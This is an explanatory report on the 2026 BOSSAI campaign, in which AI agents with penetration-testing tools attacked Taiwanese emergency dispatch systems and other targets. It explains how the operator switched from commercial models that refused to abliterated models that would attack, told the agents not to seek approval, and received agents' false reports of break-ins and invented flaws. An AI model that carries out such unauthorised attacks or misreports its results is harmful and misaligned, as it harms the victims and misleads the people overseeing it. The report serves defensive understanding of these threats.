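# The BOSSAI attacks on Taiwan's emergency services and other targets, 2026

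## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

BOSSAI is a set of twelve AI agents, meaning language models with software tools and a goal to pursue, whose operator used them to attack hundreds of organisations in eleven countries in 2026. Those figures come from *BOSSAI*, a report that the research unit of the cybersecurity company Acronis published on 4 November. The agents collected data or got into systems at only about ten organisations, all of them in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico, according to The Hacker News' account of Acronis' findings, *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The worst confirmed harm in Taiwan was to the emergency services, where the agents copied ambulance and fire dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei. Acronis attributes the whole campaign to one person in Hualien, a city on Taiwan's east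 coast, but Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, part of the Ministry of Justice, accuses three people. The Bureau alleges that the three, whom no court has convicted, ran BOSSAI to obtain ambulance dispatch data and sold that data to funeral businesses, as 張 (2026) reported for the news site Newtalk in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*.

"Operator" here means whoever directed the agents, whether one person or three. Acronis calls the agents a "mesh", which suggests more of a network than there was, since the operator transferred text from one agent to another by hand.

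### The order of events

The criminal case grew out of a dispute over a funeral. On 2 September police in Zhongli, a district of the northern city of Taoyuan, caught a man surnamed Su, according to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026). They suspected Su of telling bereaved families that a public agency had sent him, charging them heavily and then not doing the work. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, describes a furious argument with one such family that brought the police to the scene. Police and Investigation Bureau officers then investigated how Su had heard of the deaths. Officials announced the result on 16 November, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026).

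| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| April | Attacks begin on the dispatch systems of national and local fire agencies | Investigation Bureau, in 張 |
| 2 September | Zhongli police catch Su | Police, in 報新聞 |
| 4 November | Acronis publishes its report on BOSSAI | Acronis |
| 10 and 12 November | Police carry out searches and arrest four men | Police, in 報新聞 |
| 12 and 13 November | Eight teams search homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan | Investigation Bureau, in 張 |
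| 16 November | The Investigation Bureau announces the case | Radar Digital |

The police and the Bureau give search dates that overlap but don't match. The police count four men and the Bureau three, because the police include a dealer in second-hand radio equipment, whom they accuse of selling radios but not of hacking.

The police said their tracing work took more than two months, so the criminal case was well under way when Acronis published its report. It is unclear whether the company had warned anyone beforehand. The Hacker News noted that the report does not mention whether anyone told the affected organisations or the Taiwanese authorities.

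The accounts of the victims are harder to reconcile. The authorities say the suspects entered the systems of the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department. The clearest theft in Acronis's findings is from Taipei, and at the National Fire Agency it found only an attempt to guess logins on a sign-on portal, with no confirmed entry. The different periods covered may explain part of the gap. Acronis worked from files on the operator's own server and, according to Radar Digital, observed 12 days of activity, while the Bureau says the campaign began in April. Radar Digital also points out that the technical findings do not tie the three suspects to every attack abroad.

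### Agents, harnesses and MCP servers

A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is built on the same kind of model, but its output can trigger actions in other software, over many steps, without a person specifying each one. Taiwan's digital ministry (moda) made this distinction in its *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* (2026), using the popular open-source agent OpenClaw as an example. The ministry said such programs complete tasks on their own initiative, connect to outside services and operate the computer they run on.

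The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It sends the model a goal and a list of the available tools, and the model returns text that names one tool and the settings to use. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to a running log and sends the log back to the model, which produces the next instruction. This loop continues until the model's output marks the job as finished, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. The harness also keeps notes, because a model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next.

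If the model misreads a failed test as a success in one round of the loop, every later round builds on the error. Users can choose how closely to supervise the loop, and can make the harness stop for approval before each command. According to Acronis, the BOSSAI operator instead instructed the agents not to bother their owner.

An MCP server is usually a small adapter program that connects an AI model to a particular tool. It operates the tool and gives the model a description, in a fixed format, of what the tool does, which inputs it needs and what it returns. This removes most of the tedious work of connecting models to tools, each of which has its own commands and style of output. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Office workers use MCP servers to link models to calendars and document stores, while BOSSAI's linked them to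 security programs. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) names several of these programs, including three that security staff have used for years: Nmap, which maps the machines on a network; Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks on known flaws; and Hydra, which guesses passwords.

The operator also had graphics processors at home or nearby for running models, and a fleet of virtual private servers. A virtual private server, or VPS, is a share of a computer in a data centre that anyone can rent by the month. The Investigation Bureau alleges that the suspects relayed the attacks through servers outside Taiwan, so that the attacks appeared to start there.

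A commercial model is one that a company offers as a service or product with its safety training in place. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. An abliterated model is an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The BOSSAI operator used commercial models mostly to build and maintain the system, and abliterated ones for nearly all of the attacking.

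### Penetration testing, and why its tools serve attackers

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The owner normally gives permission in a signed engagement letter, which lists the machines the tester may touch, known as the "scope" of the test. In the BOSSAI files, commercial models repeatedly requested proof of legal authority from the operator, and some agents skipped promising targets as out of scope, although no owner had agreed to a scope.

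Testers and intruders need much the same things from software. Both have to find the machines, work out which one is weak and show that the weakness is real, and a network scan produces the same traffic whether or not the owner has agreed. Many of the best tools are open source, so anyone can read, change and use the code for free. This lets defenders check what a tool does before they run it on their own network, and lets a small hospital or town hall test itself without a large budget. It also makes the same tools available to people without permission. Taoyuan's fire department, one of the alleged victims, listed regular penetration tests among its responses to the case, 張 reported, so it will probably use some of the same programs.

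Newer agentic platforms combine a harness, a set of tools and the instructions for an attack in one package. Acronis found that the BOSSAI operator used open-source ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls such packages "agentic offensive frameworks" in its 1 December bulletin, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), and names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples. By then, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Greig describes the same five products as penetration testing platforms. Both labels are accurate, because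 the products can be used either to attack a target or to test it with its owner's consent.

CISA judges that these frameworks leave attackers' techniques, and the weaknesses they look for, as they were. The gain is in speed and in the number of targets. The techniques in the BOSSAI case bear this out, since the ones that come up most often are all much older than AI agents:

- An API, or application programming interface, is an interface through which one program asks another for data. The agents drew the Taipei dispatch records from one.
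- SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. The agents used it to extract account data from a Taiwanese lending firm.
- Default credentials are the username and password that a product ships with, and they work for anybody until the owner changes them. A company that supplies fire-dispatch technology still had them on a database control panel.
- A web shell is a small program that an intruder plants on a web server in order to send it commands from a distance. The agents tried to plant one at the same supplier and failed.

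### What Taiwan's 119 system records

People in Taiwan dial 119 for both fires and ambulances because the fire service runs the public ambulances. Each city and county has its own fire department, whose command centre answers the calls and sends out crews. The National Fire Agency, part of the Ministry of the Interior, oversees the service nationally and has its own information systems. Because the systems are separate, an intruder in one city's dispatch system does not automatically gain access to another's. But the systems exchange data, and those connections are a possible way in. Taoyuan's fire department said after the arrests that it had adjusted the security of its links with other systems.

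A call to 119 produces a dispatch record. The Taipei records contain the time of the incident, the type of response, the status of the case and a location down to the street. The Hacker News stresses that they are case records and do not track ambulances live. The police describe the Taoyuan data similarly, as the time, place and type of each call, but they also call it real-time dispatch information, and timing was what mattered most to the alleged buyers. Calls for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest (OHCA) were in particular demand. Most OHCA patients do not survive, so a funeral business can use a new entry with a street location to find a family that may soon need its services.

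Ambulance crews' patient care records are stored separately from dispatch entries and are far more intimate. The Taipei fire department platform that the agents found held ECG heart readings and video from inside ambulances, with patient data from 2018. Dispatchers also talk to crews by radio, and the police allege that Su bought radios already programmed with the fire service's channels and listened in. If so, some of the information in the Taoyuan case reached the funeral trade without AI.

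### Exposed, accessed, taken

News reports on BOSSAI use "breach" for very different degrees of harm, so this report uses three more specific terms. Data is "exposed" if outsiders can view it, whether or not anyone has looked. A system is "accessed" once someone has entered it without permission. Data is "taken" only if someone has copied it out.

At the Taipei emergency services, the patient care platform required no login, so its records were exposed, while the dispatch records were taken. Acronis's summary lists medical data among the things stolen, but its detailed account of the patient platform describes only exposure, as The Hacker News observed. Exposure is the safer reading, though other visitors may have obtained the data without leaving a trace in the operator's files.

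At the dispatch-technology supplier, the agents used the default password to open a database with at least 18 tables. This counts as access, but the findings do not establish that the agents copied the contents. Two Thai universities are harder to classify. The agents confirmed that SQL injection was possible at both, but Lagonsin reports no confirmed theft from either, so they fall somewhere between exposed and accessed.

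The headline figure of "hundreds of organisations" counts targets, some of which may only have been scanned. The figure of "about ten" combines targets where the agents entered a system with those where they collected data, so it is not a count of thefts. Many targets fit none of the three grades. For example, the agents scanned fire-department systems in five cities to identify their software, but no break-in was confirmed. At Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist.

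## What Acronis found on the attacker's server

The police and the Investigation Bureau traced the BOSSAI suspects by checking the fire service's systems for abnormal connections and comparing those with traces of internet use, 報新聞 reported. Acronis's researchers instead came across the attacker's own server, which looked like a misconfigured development system, the sort of computer a programmer sets up for testing and leaves unsecured. It was the platform from which the operator was running the attacks, according to The Hacker News, and it held more than 90,000 files.

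The files included the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and victims' data. Their range matters more than their number, because a single open-source tool can contain thousands of files. Investigators often have to piece together an attack from fragments on several machines, but here Acronis found the instructions, tools and results in one place.

Acronis dates its investigation only to the "recent weeks" before it published on 4 November. The researchers watched the operation for 12 days, according to *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* (Reyes, 2026), a short summary of The Hacker News' article. They therefore saw the system at work as well as what it had left behind. Those 12 days probably fell after 2 September, when police caught the funeral operator Su. If so, the agents were still running while detectives were trying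 to learn how Su had heard of the deaths.

Researchers have discovered other operations because attackers left their servers exposed. The DFIR Report's *bissa scanner exposed ai assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) is based on one such server, which held more than 13,000 files. Its operator had used OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build and refine a platform for breaking into many organisations at once. Exposed servers let researchers study operations in detail, but the sample is skewed because it excludes operators who secure their servers.

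### What the files can and cannot prove

Unlike a victim's logs, the attacker's files also record activity that never reached a victim, such as requests that a model refused and targets that an agent skipped. Without these files, nobody outside the operation would know that commercial models had refused requests from the operator. But each type of file leaves out some of what happened.

| Files on the server | What they can establish | What they leave open |
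|---|---|---|
| Agents' conversations | The operator's instructions, the steps each agent took and the results it reported | Whether those results were true |
| Command history | Which commands someone or something ran | Who typed them and, often, what came back |
| Hacking tools | What the operator had the means to do | Whether the operator used a given tool |
| Credentials | That the operator held a login | Where it came from and whether it still worked |
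| Victims' data | That a copy reached the server | Who else received one |

The agents' conversations need the most checking because a language model can confidently report a break-in that never happened. Acronis recorded many examples of agents failing or hallucinating (inventing facts). A reported success is more credible if the tool's raw output matches it or if the victim's data is on the server. For example, a scanner reported a critical flaw at the national disaster-response centre, but that report alone would have been misleading.

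The BOSSAI operator had a list of about 206,800 home phone records from Mexico, with names and addresses. According to Reyes, the list came from government statistics, postal code lists and data from the telecoms authority. It could be mistaken for data stolen from a telephone company.

Acronis watched the server live for 12 days, but the stored conversations and command histories can go back much further. How far back they go, and whether they reach the April attacks, depends on what the operator kept. Reyes writes that in at least eight countries, the agents had scanned or queued targets but had not yet attacked them when the researchers looked, so Acronis could not see how those cases turned out. The operator also rented other servers, whose contents may have been different.

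The largest gap is what happened to the data after it was copied. A server can record a file leaving it, but not a deal made by phone or in person. This matters in Taiwan because the Bureau's central allegation is that the data was sold. Acronis could not determine the motive from the files. In its summary, it presumes that the operator wanted money and calls any further goal or affiliation unclear, but in its introduction it describes the same activity as "persistent espionage campaigns". Espionage normally means gathering secrets for someone else, but Acronis identifies no such client in the summary and doesn't mention the funeral trade there.

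### One person in Hualien

The Hacker News reports that Acronis is highly confident the attacker is a single person based in Hualien City. Security companies borrowed the term "high confidence" from intelligence agencies, where it describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean certainty. Each company sets its own standard for using it. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found an unrelated operator after a misconfigured AI agent exposed the operator's activity. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Unit 42 had only moderate confidence that the operator was in Zhuhai, China.

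Acronis discusses the attribution alongside the operator's exposed tools, which suggests that the evidence for it came largely from the server. Press accounts have repeated the conclusion more often than the reasoning. Reyes, for example, gives the city and the level of confidence but no grounds for either. A server can hold several kinds of clues to where a person is. It often logs the network address behind each login, which can point to a city. The hours of activity suggest a time zone, the operator's instructions show their language and local expressions, and an account name may appear elsewhere under a real identity. An intruder can disguise any one of these, but keeping them all consistent over weeks of work is harder.

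The attribution contains two claims, and the evidence for them is not equally good. The Hualien part has some outside support, since some of the homes the Investigation Bureau searched were there, although 張 does not say who lived in them.

The claim that the attacker was a single person is weaker. Command histories identify accounts, so two people who share a login can look like one. The copying of text by hand between agents could be the work of one person or of colleagues taking turns. The Bureau accuses three people, and the suspected hackers had a group name, "bossjy", according to 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團 入侵救護系統「即時搶屍」詐財不辦事* (2026). The name resembles "BOSSAI", but that doesn't prove who did what.

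Both accounts could be right if one suspect operated this server and the others ran different machines or dealt with the buyers. The police say all three had backgrounds in information technology, which makes it a little less likely that one was the hacker and the other two were salesmen. Alternatively, Acronis may have mistaken a small team for one person, or the authorities may have overstated a suspect's role.

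Attackers could also have planted clues to mislead investigators, as is possible in any attribution of this kind. Tenable considered a "false flag" in a separate case, an attack on Taiwanese government agencies, along with state sponsorship and the work of a contractor close to a state. For BOSSAI, deception seems a remote possibility. Someone could plant a few clues pointing to Hualien, but the Bureau's inquiry, which began with a funeral, led to the same city.

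### The "AI-augmented threat actor"

Acronis introduces the term "AI-augmented threat actor", or AAT, for this kind of attacker. "Threat actor" is the security industry's term for whoever is behind an attack, and "augmented" means that AI extends what that person can do. The term therefore excludes software that picks its own targets and attacks them with nobody in charge. It fits what was on the server, because a person had built and directed the system, while the agents did the scanning and most of the attacking.

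The label "AI-augmented" doesn't indicate how skilled an attacker is. Acronis compares BOSSAI to the complex agent systems that many professionals try to build at work, but the security company SOCRadar used the same label for an operation whose operator couldn't find the output files, according to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026). Unlike older labels such as "state-sponsored", it also doesn't indicate motive or backing, so it can't fill the gaps in the attribution.

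### Whether anyone warned the victims

Researchers who find stolen data on a server usually try to tell the victims or the national computer emergency response team before they publish. According to The Hacker News, Acronis did not say in its report whether it had done so, or whether outsiders can still reach the exposed data. Reyes advises readers to treat both points as unknown.

The second point is more urgent for patients. Press reports have publicised the open patient platform in Taipei, and if it is still open, attackers will not need AI agents to get in.

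Acronis may have given warnings in private, since police sometimes ask researchers to keep quiet during an investigation. Taoyuan's fire department did receive a warning from someone, because it said it made its security changes after "receiving intelligence", a phrase that both 張 and 詹 report. Neither gives the date or source of that intelligence. It most likely came from the investigators, because checking the fire service's connection records would have put them in touch with the people who run its systems. The statement covers only Taoyuan, and the open patient platform was in Taipei.

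The police began their searches six days after Acronis published its report. If Acronis had not coordinated with the authorities, publishing gave the suspects six days to wipe their devices. The police seized phones, computers, tablets and notebooks, but have not described what was on them. They credit their own tracing work and do not mention Acronis, so the two investigations may well have run separately.

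### How far to trust Acronis's account

Acronis sells backup and security software, including tools that detect intruders. More than 21,000 service providers use its products, and its managed detection service, in which staff monitor customers' systems, has been growing by over 50% a quarter, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Acronis stories*. The company therefore benefits if readers worry about AI attackers, which is a reason for caution about its broadest claims, such as that the case shows "the shape of things yet to come".

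However, Acronis also writes that the agents made frequent mistakes and at times produced more data than one person could handle, that the altered local models were less effective than the commercial ones, and that the failure rate of AI agents is "severely underreported". A company that only wanted to alarm its customers would have had little reason to dwell on these problems. The specific findings about what worked and what failed deserve more trust than the general verdict on how effective a lone operator can be, since few of the targets yielded anything.

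The summary, which makes a poorly supported claim that medical data was stolen, is also the least careful part of the report. Many readers will read only the summary, as will some of the journalists who repeat its claims.

The press coverage adds little independent support. Cerrudo (2026), in *One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services*, credited the discovery to Acronis on the day the report came out. Reyes worked from The Hacker News, which had worked from Acronis, and therefore claimed only moderate confidence in the analysis. Some details also changed between reports. Acronis wrote "eleven countries", while The Hacker News wrote "at least 11". The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *AI代理人資安威脅加劇 台灣緊急應變系統曾遭攻擊網鎖定*, drew on a Security Affairs digest and reported that BOSSAI had tried to paralyse critical operations, but Acronis's summary describes break-ins and theft,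 with no attempt to shut down an emergency service.

The Investigation Bureau is the closest to a second source. It also describes an automated attack system called BOSSAI that used several AI agents against dispatch systems. It made this public 12 days after Acronis published, so it could have taken the name from the company's report, but by then it had its own suspects and evidence. Other organisations can partly check Acronis's account by searching their logs for the indicators of compromise the company published, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints. A match would show that the attacks reached a particular network, but not who sent them. The seized computers are more likely to show that, if prosecutors present their contents in court.

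## How the twelve agents divided the work

Nine of BOSSAI's twelve agents were active while Acronis was watching. The other three were idle, though they may have worked earlier in the campaign. Acronis describes the agents' roles as separate but at times overlapping, with some agents building and maintaining the servers and others scanning for weaknesses and attacking. Radar Digital lists developing tools as another role.

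Neither Acronis's summary nor the press coverage lists the agents individually or gives the number that did each job. The accounts also divide the work differently. Lagonsin includes report writing, and SpringNews' *BOSSAI แฮกเกอร์คุม AI 12 ตัวโจมตีทั่วโลก* (2026), which cites Thailand's national cybersecurity agency, includes data extraction. The table therefore lists the work by role.

| Role | Work involved | Reported by | What these accounts leave open |
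|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Building and maintaining servers | Acronis, Lagonsin, Radar Digital | How many agents shared the work |
| Tool-making | Developing software for the operation | Radar Digital | Which tools the agents wrote and which the operator downloaded |
| Finding weaknesses | Surveying and scanning targets' systems | Acronis, Lagonsin, Radar Digital, SpringNews | Whether agents specialised by country or type of target |
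| Attack | Using a weakness to get in | Acronis, Lagonsin, Radar Digital | Which agent was behind each break-in |
| Data extraction | Copying data out | SpringNews | Whether this was a separate job or the last step of an attack |
| Reporting | Writing up results | Lagonsin | Whether one agent did this for the rest |
| Idle (three agents) | None during the observation | Lagonsin, Radar Digital | What the operator had meant them to do |

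A single agent doing all the work would soon lose earlier results, because its log grows with every command and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Separate agents can also run on different models, which mattered here because the commercial models used for building refused to carry out attacks.

The nine active agents may not all have been working at the same time. Acronis describes the locally run models as short of computing resources, and agents that share a few graphics processors may have to take turns. Lagonsin says the operator also rented computing power but doesn't say how much.

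### What the harnesses, MCP servers and testing platforms contributed

The operator used several harnesses, each of which would have run the loop for its own agents and sent them their standing instructions. Different harnesses tend to store notes in different places and formats, which may be one reason results did not pass between agents automatically. The accounts of the case don't explain why they didn't.

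The MCP servers gave the agents their tools. Besides the scanner, the attack collection and the password guesser already described, Lagonsin lists three kinds of software:

- sqlmap, which tests websites for SQL injection and can extract data through the flaws it finds.
- Ghidra, which takes finished programs apart so that an analyst can work out what they do without the original code.
- Browser automation frameworks, which open web pages, click buttons and fill in forms as a visitor would.

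All of these existed before AI agents, and a person can run them without a model, but an agent also does the work between commands.

The open-source penetration-testing platforms also supplied some of the method. Lagonsin doesn't name the ones in BOSSAI, but HexStrike AI, which is on CISA's list, gives an idea of what they offer. *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting* (Debatty, 2026) explains that it is an MCP server whose documentation claims support for 127 tools. It also has a "decision engine" that analyses a target and selects a testing strategy. A product like this chooses what to try first for the user, which used to take experience.

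A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen shows how much the software around a model matters. The firm asked 18 models to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the thing to assess is increasingly the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy, because tests of models alone understate the risk. BOSSAI only partly fits that argument. Its operator could give the agents harnesses, tools and plenty of autonomy, but the weakness of the attacking models still showed in their results.

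Acronis says the case raises questions about the future of open-source testing platforms. ThreatBook has already discontinued one it developed, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Withdrawing the platform stops the developer's updates but doesn't remove existing copies, so it is likely to inconvenience honest testers at least as much as attackers.

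### One job from start to finish

The search for weak university systems in Thailand is the best-documented example of a job passing through BOSSAI. Lagonsin reports that the operator began with infrastructure search tools, which are search engines that index internet-connected servers and the software on them. A user can list a country's university systems this way without contacting any of them.

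The resulting list had 489 potential targets, each a single system or connection point, at 45 institutions. The operator then prioritized the targets that seemed most likely to be vulnerable. It is unclear whether the operator ranked them by hand or had an agent do it.

The tests for SQL injection came next. Lagonsin writes that the operator often continued an attack by pasting one agent's report into another agent's conversation, but doesn't tie this to a particular university. Typically, one agent scanned a site and wrote a report, the operator copied it to an attacking agent, and that agent started from the report's findings.

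The tests confirmed a usable flaw at five of the 45 universities, and the agents took data from three of them. The websites of the other 40 may have had no usable flaws, or the agents may have missed them or never tested for them. SpringNews says that all 45 were scanned, but The Hacker News says only that the attacker selected them as potential targets.

A list on which most entries lead nowhere is still useful to an attacker if each entry takes little time, which is the main attraction of using agents for this work. It takes more time once a person has to read the results.

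### Whether "mesh" and "autonomous" are fair words

BOSSAI's layout was closer to a star, with the operator in the middle, than to a mesh network, in which machines connect directly to one another. Its nine active agents did not communicate with each other. Acronis writes that the agents were "working together to achieve compromise", which is true in the sense that several could contribute to one attack, but only after a person had moved the text between them.

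An agent could keep working while the operator slept, but the next one could not start on its results until the operator came back to pass them on by hand. The receiving agent had only the text the operator pasted, so if it got a report without the raw output, it could not easily check whether the report was right. Each handover also gave the operator a chance to notice a mistake before another agent acted on it.

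Better coordination was technically possible by then. In the July attack on Taiwanese government agencies, up to eight subagents worked at the same time and changed their approach when a technique failed, according to an expert quoted by TechRadar. "Mesh" is a poor description of BOSSAI and could lead defenders to expect a faster, better-coordinated opponent than the one Acronis found.

"Autonomous" is a fairer description of how an agent handled a single task. Once an agent had a goal, it could choose and run many commands without approval, a degree of freedom Acronis considers "excessive". The word is less suited to a whole attack. Booz Allen uses it for operations in which AI carries out much of an intrusion and people step in only at critical decision points, but BOSSAI's operator also had to step in at routine points to get results from one agent to the next. Radar Digital's statement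 that the system did not work entirely on its own is accurate, as is the Investigation Bureau's milder term, an "automated" attack system.

### What the agents got wrong

The agents reported weaknesses that did not exist. Acronis links such false findings to lower-tier language models, especially when they handle large amounts of data. This was a problem for BOSSAI because scanning produces a lot of data and the operator had given most of the offensive work to lower-tier models.

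Some false findings came from tools rather than models. Lagonsin reports that one penetration-testing tool was wrong in more than half of the findings it rated as high or critical, which are the ones an attacker would look at first. Ordinary scanners produce false alarms too, so a fair comparison would need the same tool's error rate without an agent running it, which the published accounts don't give.

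Agents also classed failed attempts as successes. A website may respond to an attack with an error page, a login page or a long delay, and any of these can look like success. This mistake does more damage than an invented flaw because it comes later, when the job appears to be finished and the operator may move on to the next stage without the access it requires.

According to Radar Digital, both kinds of mistake led to incorrect reports, which hindered the operator's own work. Relaying reports manually could make this worse, because a second agent would receive the pasted report as information to act on, with nothing to distinguish what the first agent saw from what it made up. The second agent can then spend hours on a flaw that never existed and write its own report about the results.

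The altered models also missed vulnerable targets, Lagonsin notes. These errors are the hardest to count because, unlike false alarms, they usually leave no record to check. BOSSAI's targets could therefore include more weak systems than the agents found, and the absence of a break-in does not prove that the systems of an organisation on the target list were secure.

Finally, the agents at times produced more output than one person could read. The operator was the only person who could catch the errors, so the volume weakened the main check on quality. SpringNews describes AI-assisted scanning as fast, accurate and able to cover a huge number of systems. The BOSSAI files support the claims about speed and coverage much better than the one about accuracy.

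### "Do not bother the operator"

The operator probably told the agents not to bother their owner because nine agents stopping to ask for approval would have interrupted one person all day, and that person was already busy passing text between them. The instruction also meant that an agent facing an unclear choice had to settle it alone.

In one such choice, an agent came across a Honduran military system during a search related to Mexico and dropped it as out of scope. Acronis calls the target a military base, while Lagonsin calls it a "host", meaning a computer on a network. Both descriptions could be correct if the computer belonged to the base, and in either case the agent had not broken into anything.

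Acronis finds it ironic that the freedom meant to make the agents more productive led them to skip potentially lucrative targets. A person who saw the same search result might have dropped the Mexican task and attacked the military system, and an agent that was allowed to ask questions could at least have mentioned it.

It is less certain that the instruction caused the loss. The agent was searching for Mexican targets, so it may have discarded the Honduran system simply because it fell outside that task. The idea of a scope could also have come from a testing platform, since developers of software for lawful penetration tests have good reason to keep users within agreed limits. A habit learned in the model's training could also explain it. Even with permission to ask questions, the agent might have discarded the system without asking if it saw nothing to ask about. It is also a guess that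 the operator would have wanted the system. Someone who wanted money might have had little use for a foreign army's computer, and attacking one could have attracted much more dangerous investigators.

The decision does not show that the agents had a reliable safeguard either. They were attacking emergency services and universities at the time, so "out of scope" meant outside the assigned job, not unlawful. Acronis also warns of the opposite problem, "scope drift", in which an unrestricted agent strays from its assignment. A differently worded task could have led an agent into the Honduran system, and the operator had asked not to hear about it.

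### How much the operator gained

Acronis concludes that a single person with AI agents can operate on a scale that used to require a group. It also concludes that the agents' failures are important and have received too little attention. The company reconciles these conclusions by arguing that AI gives an attacker greater reach but doesn't necessarily make the attacker more sophisticated.

The numbers support a modest version of the first conclusion. The agents broke into or collected data from about ten organisations and, according to Reyes, attacked about 15 more without a confirmed break-in. So they actually attacked roughly 25 of their hundreds of targets. Even if there were only 200 targets, the agents got access or data from only about one in twenty.

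Yet about two in five of the roughly 25 targets that the agents attacked yielded something, a high rate for such an error-prone system. The operator had probably picked the easiest targets first, as in Thailand, so the rate might have fallen as the campaign went on. Still, the overall yield seems to have been low more because the agents had not yet attacked the targets in most of the eleven countries than because their attacks failed.

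Agents could add names to the list much faster than one person could read reports, discard false findings and paste the good ones into the next conversation. Every invented flaw and every false report of success used up some of that person's time. The errors probably hindered the operator more by delaying attacks than by making them fail. If so, the delay offers little lasting protection, because more reliable models and automatic handovers would both shorten it.

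How much of the reach came from AI is harder to establish. Scanning hundreds of systems doesn't require a language model. Nmap has been able to scan large networks since the 1990s, and a competent programmer can write a script that runs it through a long list overnight. The agents contributed by reading the results, adapting to each target and writing code, but they also made many of their mistakes in these tasks. Measuring the gain would require knowing what the same person could have done in the same weeks with the same scanners and no agents. Acronis had no such comparison, so its claim about reach rests on the size of the target list and on the fact that one person, or at most a small team, worked through part of it.

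## Which AI models refused and which carried out the attacks

The operator built BOSSAI with commercial models but turned to abliterated ones for the attacks after the commercial models resisted every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting a weakness, according to Acronis. Neither Acronis's summary nor the press coverage names the models, so readers can't use the case to compare different companies' safeguards.

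### What the commercial models did and refused to do

The accounts differ on how firmly the commercial models refused. Acronis describes "resistance", The Hacker News says the models mostly refused, and Lagonsin mentions refusals in several cases. "Resistance" could include requests for more information as well as outright refusals, so the models may have eventually given some help with a few of the prompts.

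Several models asked for proof of legal authority and refused to help when the operator didn't provide it. A lawful tester could have sent an engagement letter, but the operator had none and apparently didn't forge one.

The same models were willing to "aid and abet" the operator in other ways, as Acronis puts it. Those requests probably looked more innocent in the conversations than that phrase suggests. Programmers often ask models to set up servers and repair scripts, and such a request may not reveal what the server is for. A model that had refused to attack a website in one conversation would also have no record of that request in the next, unless the harness had saved one.

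Like some American companies' models, "Chinese commercial open-source models" refused to give hacking instructions and even lectured the operator on cyber law, according to Acronis. The phrase seems to describe models that a company both sells as a service and publishes for download. It is unclear whether the operator used the service or a downloaded copy. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* explains that a hosting service can add its own checks on a model's inputs and outputs, while a downloaded copy has only the refusals it learned in training. A lecture on the law sounds more like a result of training than of an outside filter, which would normally just block the exchange.

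Other evidence suggests that Chinese models are less consistent than this. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that the model's safeguards allow it to help agents develop working attacks. 商傳媒's *AI Agent自主入侵歐洲電信商 美國資安局令聯邦機構速修思科漏洞* (2026) describes a hacking group whose agent, built on a DeepSeek Flash model, worked for more than two weeks in an intrusion at a European telecoms company. The BOSSAI operator may have picked stricter models or worded the requests more bluntly.

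### Why the attacks ran on altered local models

Acronis says the refusals "forced" the operator to turn to abliterated models. Lagonsin says only that the refusals made the operator rely more heavily on these models, so the operator may already have been using them.

Local models also appeal to criminals because the requests never reach a company that could read them or close the account. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported in May that the developers of open-weight models have no idea how people are using them. The operator might therefore have eventually moved the attacks to local models even if the commercial ones had carried them out. But the files show repeated attempts to get commercial models to attack, so the operator apparently wanted their ability enough to risk being noticed.

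The abliterated models were less capable, slower and less accurate, but neither Acronis's summary nor Lagonsin gives figures. The closest thing to a measurement is a September 2026 experiment by Tracebit, which ran 82 attacks in a practice cloud network, some with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and the rest with abliterated builds of it. Tracebit counted how often each model gained administrator privileges, which amounts to control of the network, and timed the first critical action.

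| | Original model | Abliterated builds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached administrator privileges | 20.5% | 2.3% |
| Time to the first critical action | 13.5 minutes | 28.4 and 29.9 minutes |

Those percentages amount to about eight successes for the original and one for the altered builds, so the ninefold gap is based on very few successes. Tracebit also warns that the setups differed in other ways, and that it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone. It sells decoys that detect intruders, so it has no obvious reason to play down the threat from altered models.

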